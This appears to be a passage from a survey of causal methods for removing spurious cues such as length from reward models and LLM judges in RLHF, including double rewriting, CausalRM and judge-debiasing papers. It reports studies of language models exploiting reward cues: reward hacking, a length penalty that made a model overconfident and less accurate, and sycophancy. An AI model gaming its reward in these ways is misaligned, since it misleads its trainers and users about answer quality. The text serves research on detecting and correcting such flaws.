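When the cue was length, both penalties gave higher win rates than a standard reward model with a length penalty. When the cue was demographic group, they at best roughly halved an average measure of discrimination, from 0.121 to 0.058, with little change in answer quality as judged by GPT-4.

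### Rewriting twice

Before correcting a reward model, it helps to know how strongly an attribute such as length affects its scores. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't measure this, because long answers may also be more accurate. Researchers can ask a language model to change only the length of each answer, but it tends to make other changes too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel out these side effects by rewriting twice. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y that sets the attribute to w, which is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

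$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For an answer without it, the rewrites go in the opposite order. The method averages these differences over all answers.

To test their method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would give the vowel an effect of −2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the simpler methods became increasingly biased.

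For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing the average rewards of long and short answers did. Some of the apparent length bias is therefore due to other differences between those answers. One reward model, built partly to reduce length bias, had improved less than it seemed and may have begun to penalise complexity.

The proof that the method works assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute. Length may violate the first assumption, since lengthening an answer can add invented details while shortening it removes real ones. The method also measures only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues note that it is unclear how a measured effect carries over to a language model trained on the rewards.

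### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid having to name the cues. Their CausalRM splits the network's representation of an answer into a causal and a non-causal part, and computes the reward only from the causal part. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A reconstruction loss trains the two parts to describe the answer when combined.

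The objective can lead the encoder to put length in the causal part. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the second network can exploit it, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from the non-causal part. The reconstruction loss then favours putting it in the causal part. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and it does not distinguish spurious cues from quality.

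CausalRM nevertheless performed well when Yang and colleagues added a stock phrase to most of the preferred answers in training and to a random share of all test answers. Its accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with clean training data, while the standard reward model's was 11.4 points lower.

They also trained language models with PPO on maths problems and checked the final answers against the correct ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two datasets used in training and five others. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods for learning better representations.

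| Reward model | Training datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

This is the strongest evidence among these methods that a causal reward model can produce a better language model, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But GoalRM, which is not presented as a causal method, came within 1.5 points. In open-ended dialogue, the judge Qwen3-Max preferred the CausalRM model's answers in 55% of comparisons and the standard model's in 12%.

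Other methods leave the reward model's training unchanged. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) suppress the neurons most correlated with known biases, which make up fewer than 2% of the total. Small reward models modified this way produced language models that did about as well on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as those from a leading 70-billion-parameter reward model. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies backdoor adjustment to a model that scores reasoning steps. It treats an internal feature linked to reward hacking as the confounder and can set that feature's value directly.

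### When one cue replaces another

Removing a cue from the reward can make the language model exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels.

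A likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The experiment used a plain length penalty with one reward model and one language model, so it doesn't show that the causal methods have the same side effect. But it does show a side effect that evaluations of those methods could miss.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the reward models and test answers fixed and changes only the language model to be trained. The benchmark scores stay the same, but the outcome ranges from improvement to harm.

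A length correction tested on real reward models cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, which best-of-N selection compares, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of bias correction, including those on swapped answers, invariance penalties and Crome. None reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another, and 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a language model's quality. They recommend testing each correction on at least two language models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

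### Judges with the same weaknesses

Most of the above evaluations of open-ended answers use a language model as judge, which may share the reward model's biases. If both favour confident answers, a language model that becomes overconfident will appear to improve. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found severe biases in most of them. The judges included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. Correcting for length doesn't fully remove its effect. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which a model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

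*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias in a judge with a counterfactual test. If an edit T changes only the surface of an answer, an unbiased judge's average score s should stay the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

This is weaker than counterfactual invariance, because an edit that raises some scores and lowers others can leave the average unchanged. It also requires edits without side effects, which double rewriting aims to address. The paper corrects a judge by directly changing the judge's internal activations. *VoirDire* (2026) uses counterfactual calibration to combine the verdicts of several judges.

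*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses prompts instead of a causal method. One version warns the judge about a particular bias, and the other asks it to look for bias in its first verdict and then reconsider. For most biases, the paper tests whether the judge still picks the correct answer after a misleading cue is added. For position bias, it tests whether the verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. The swap is a perfect counterfactual because it changes no words in either answer, but a judge that always picks the longer answer would still pass.
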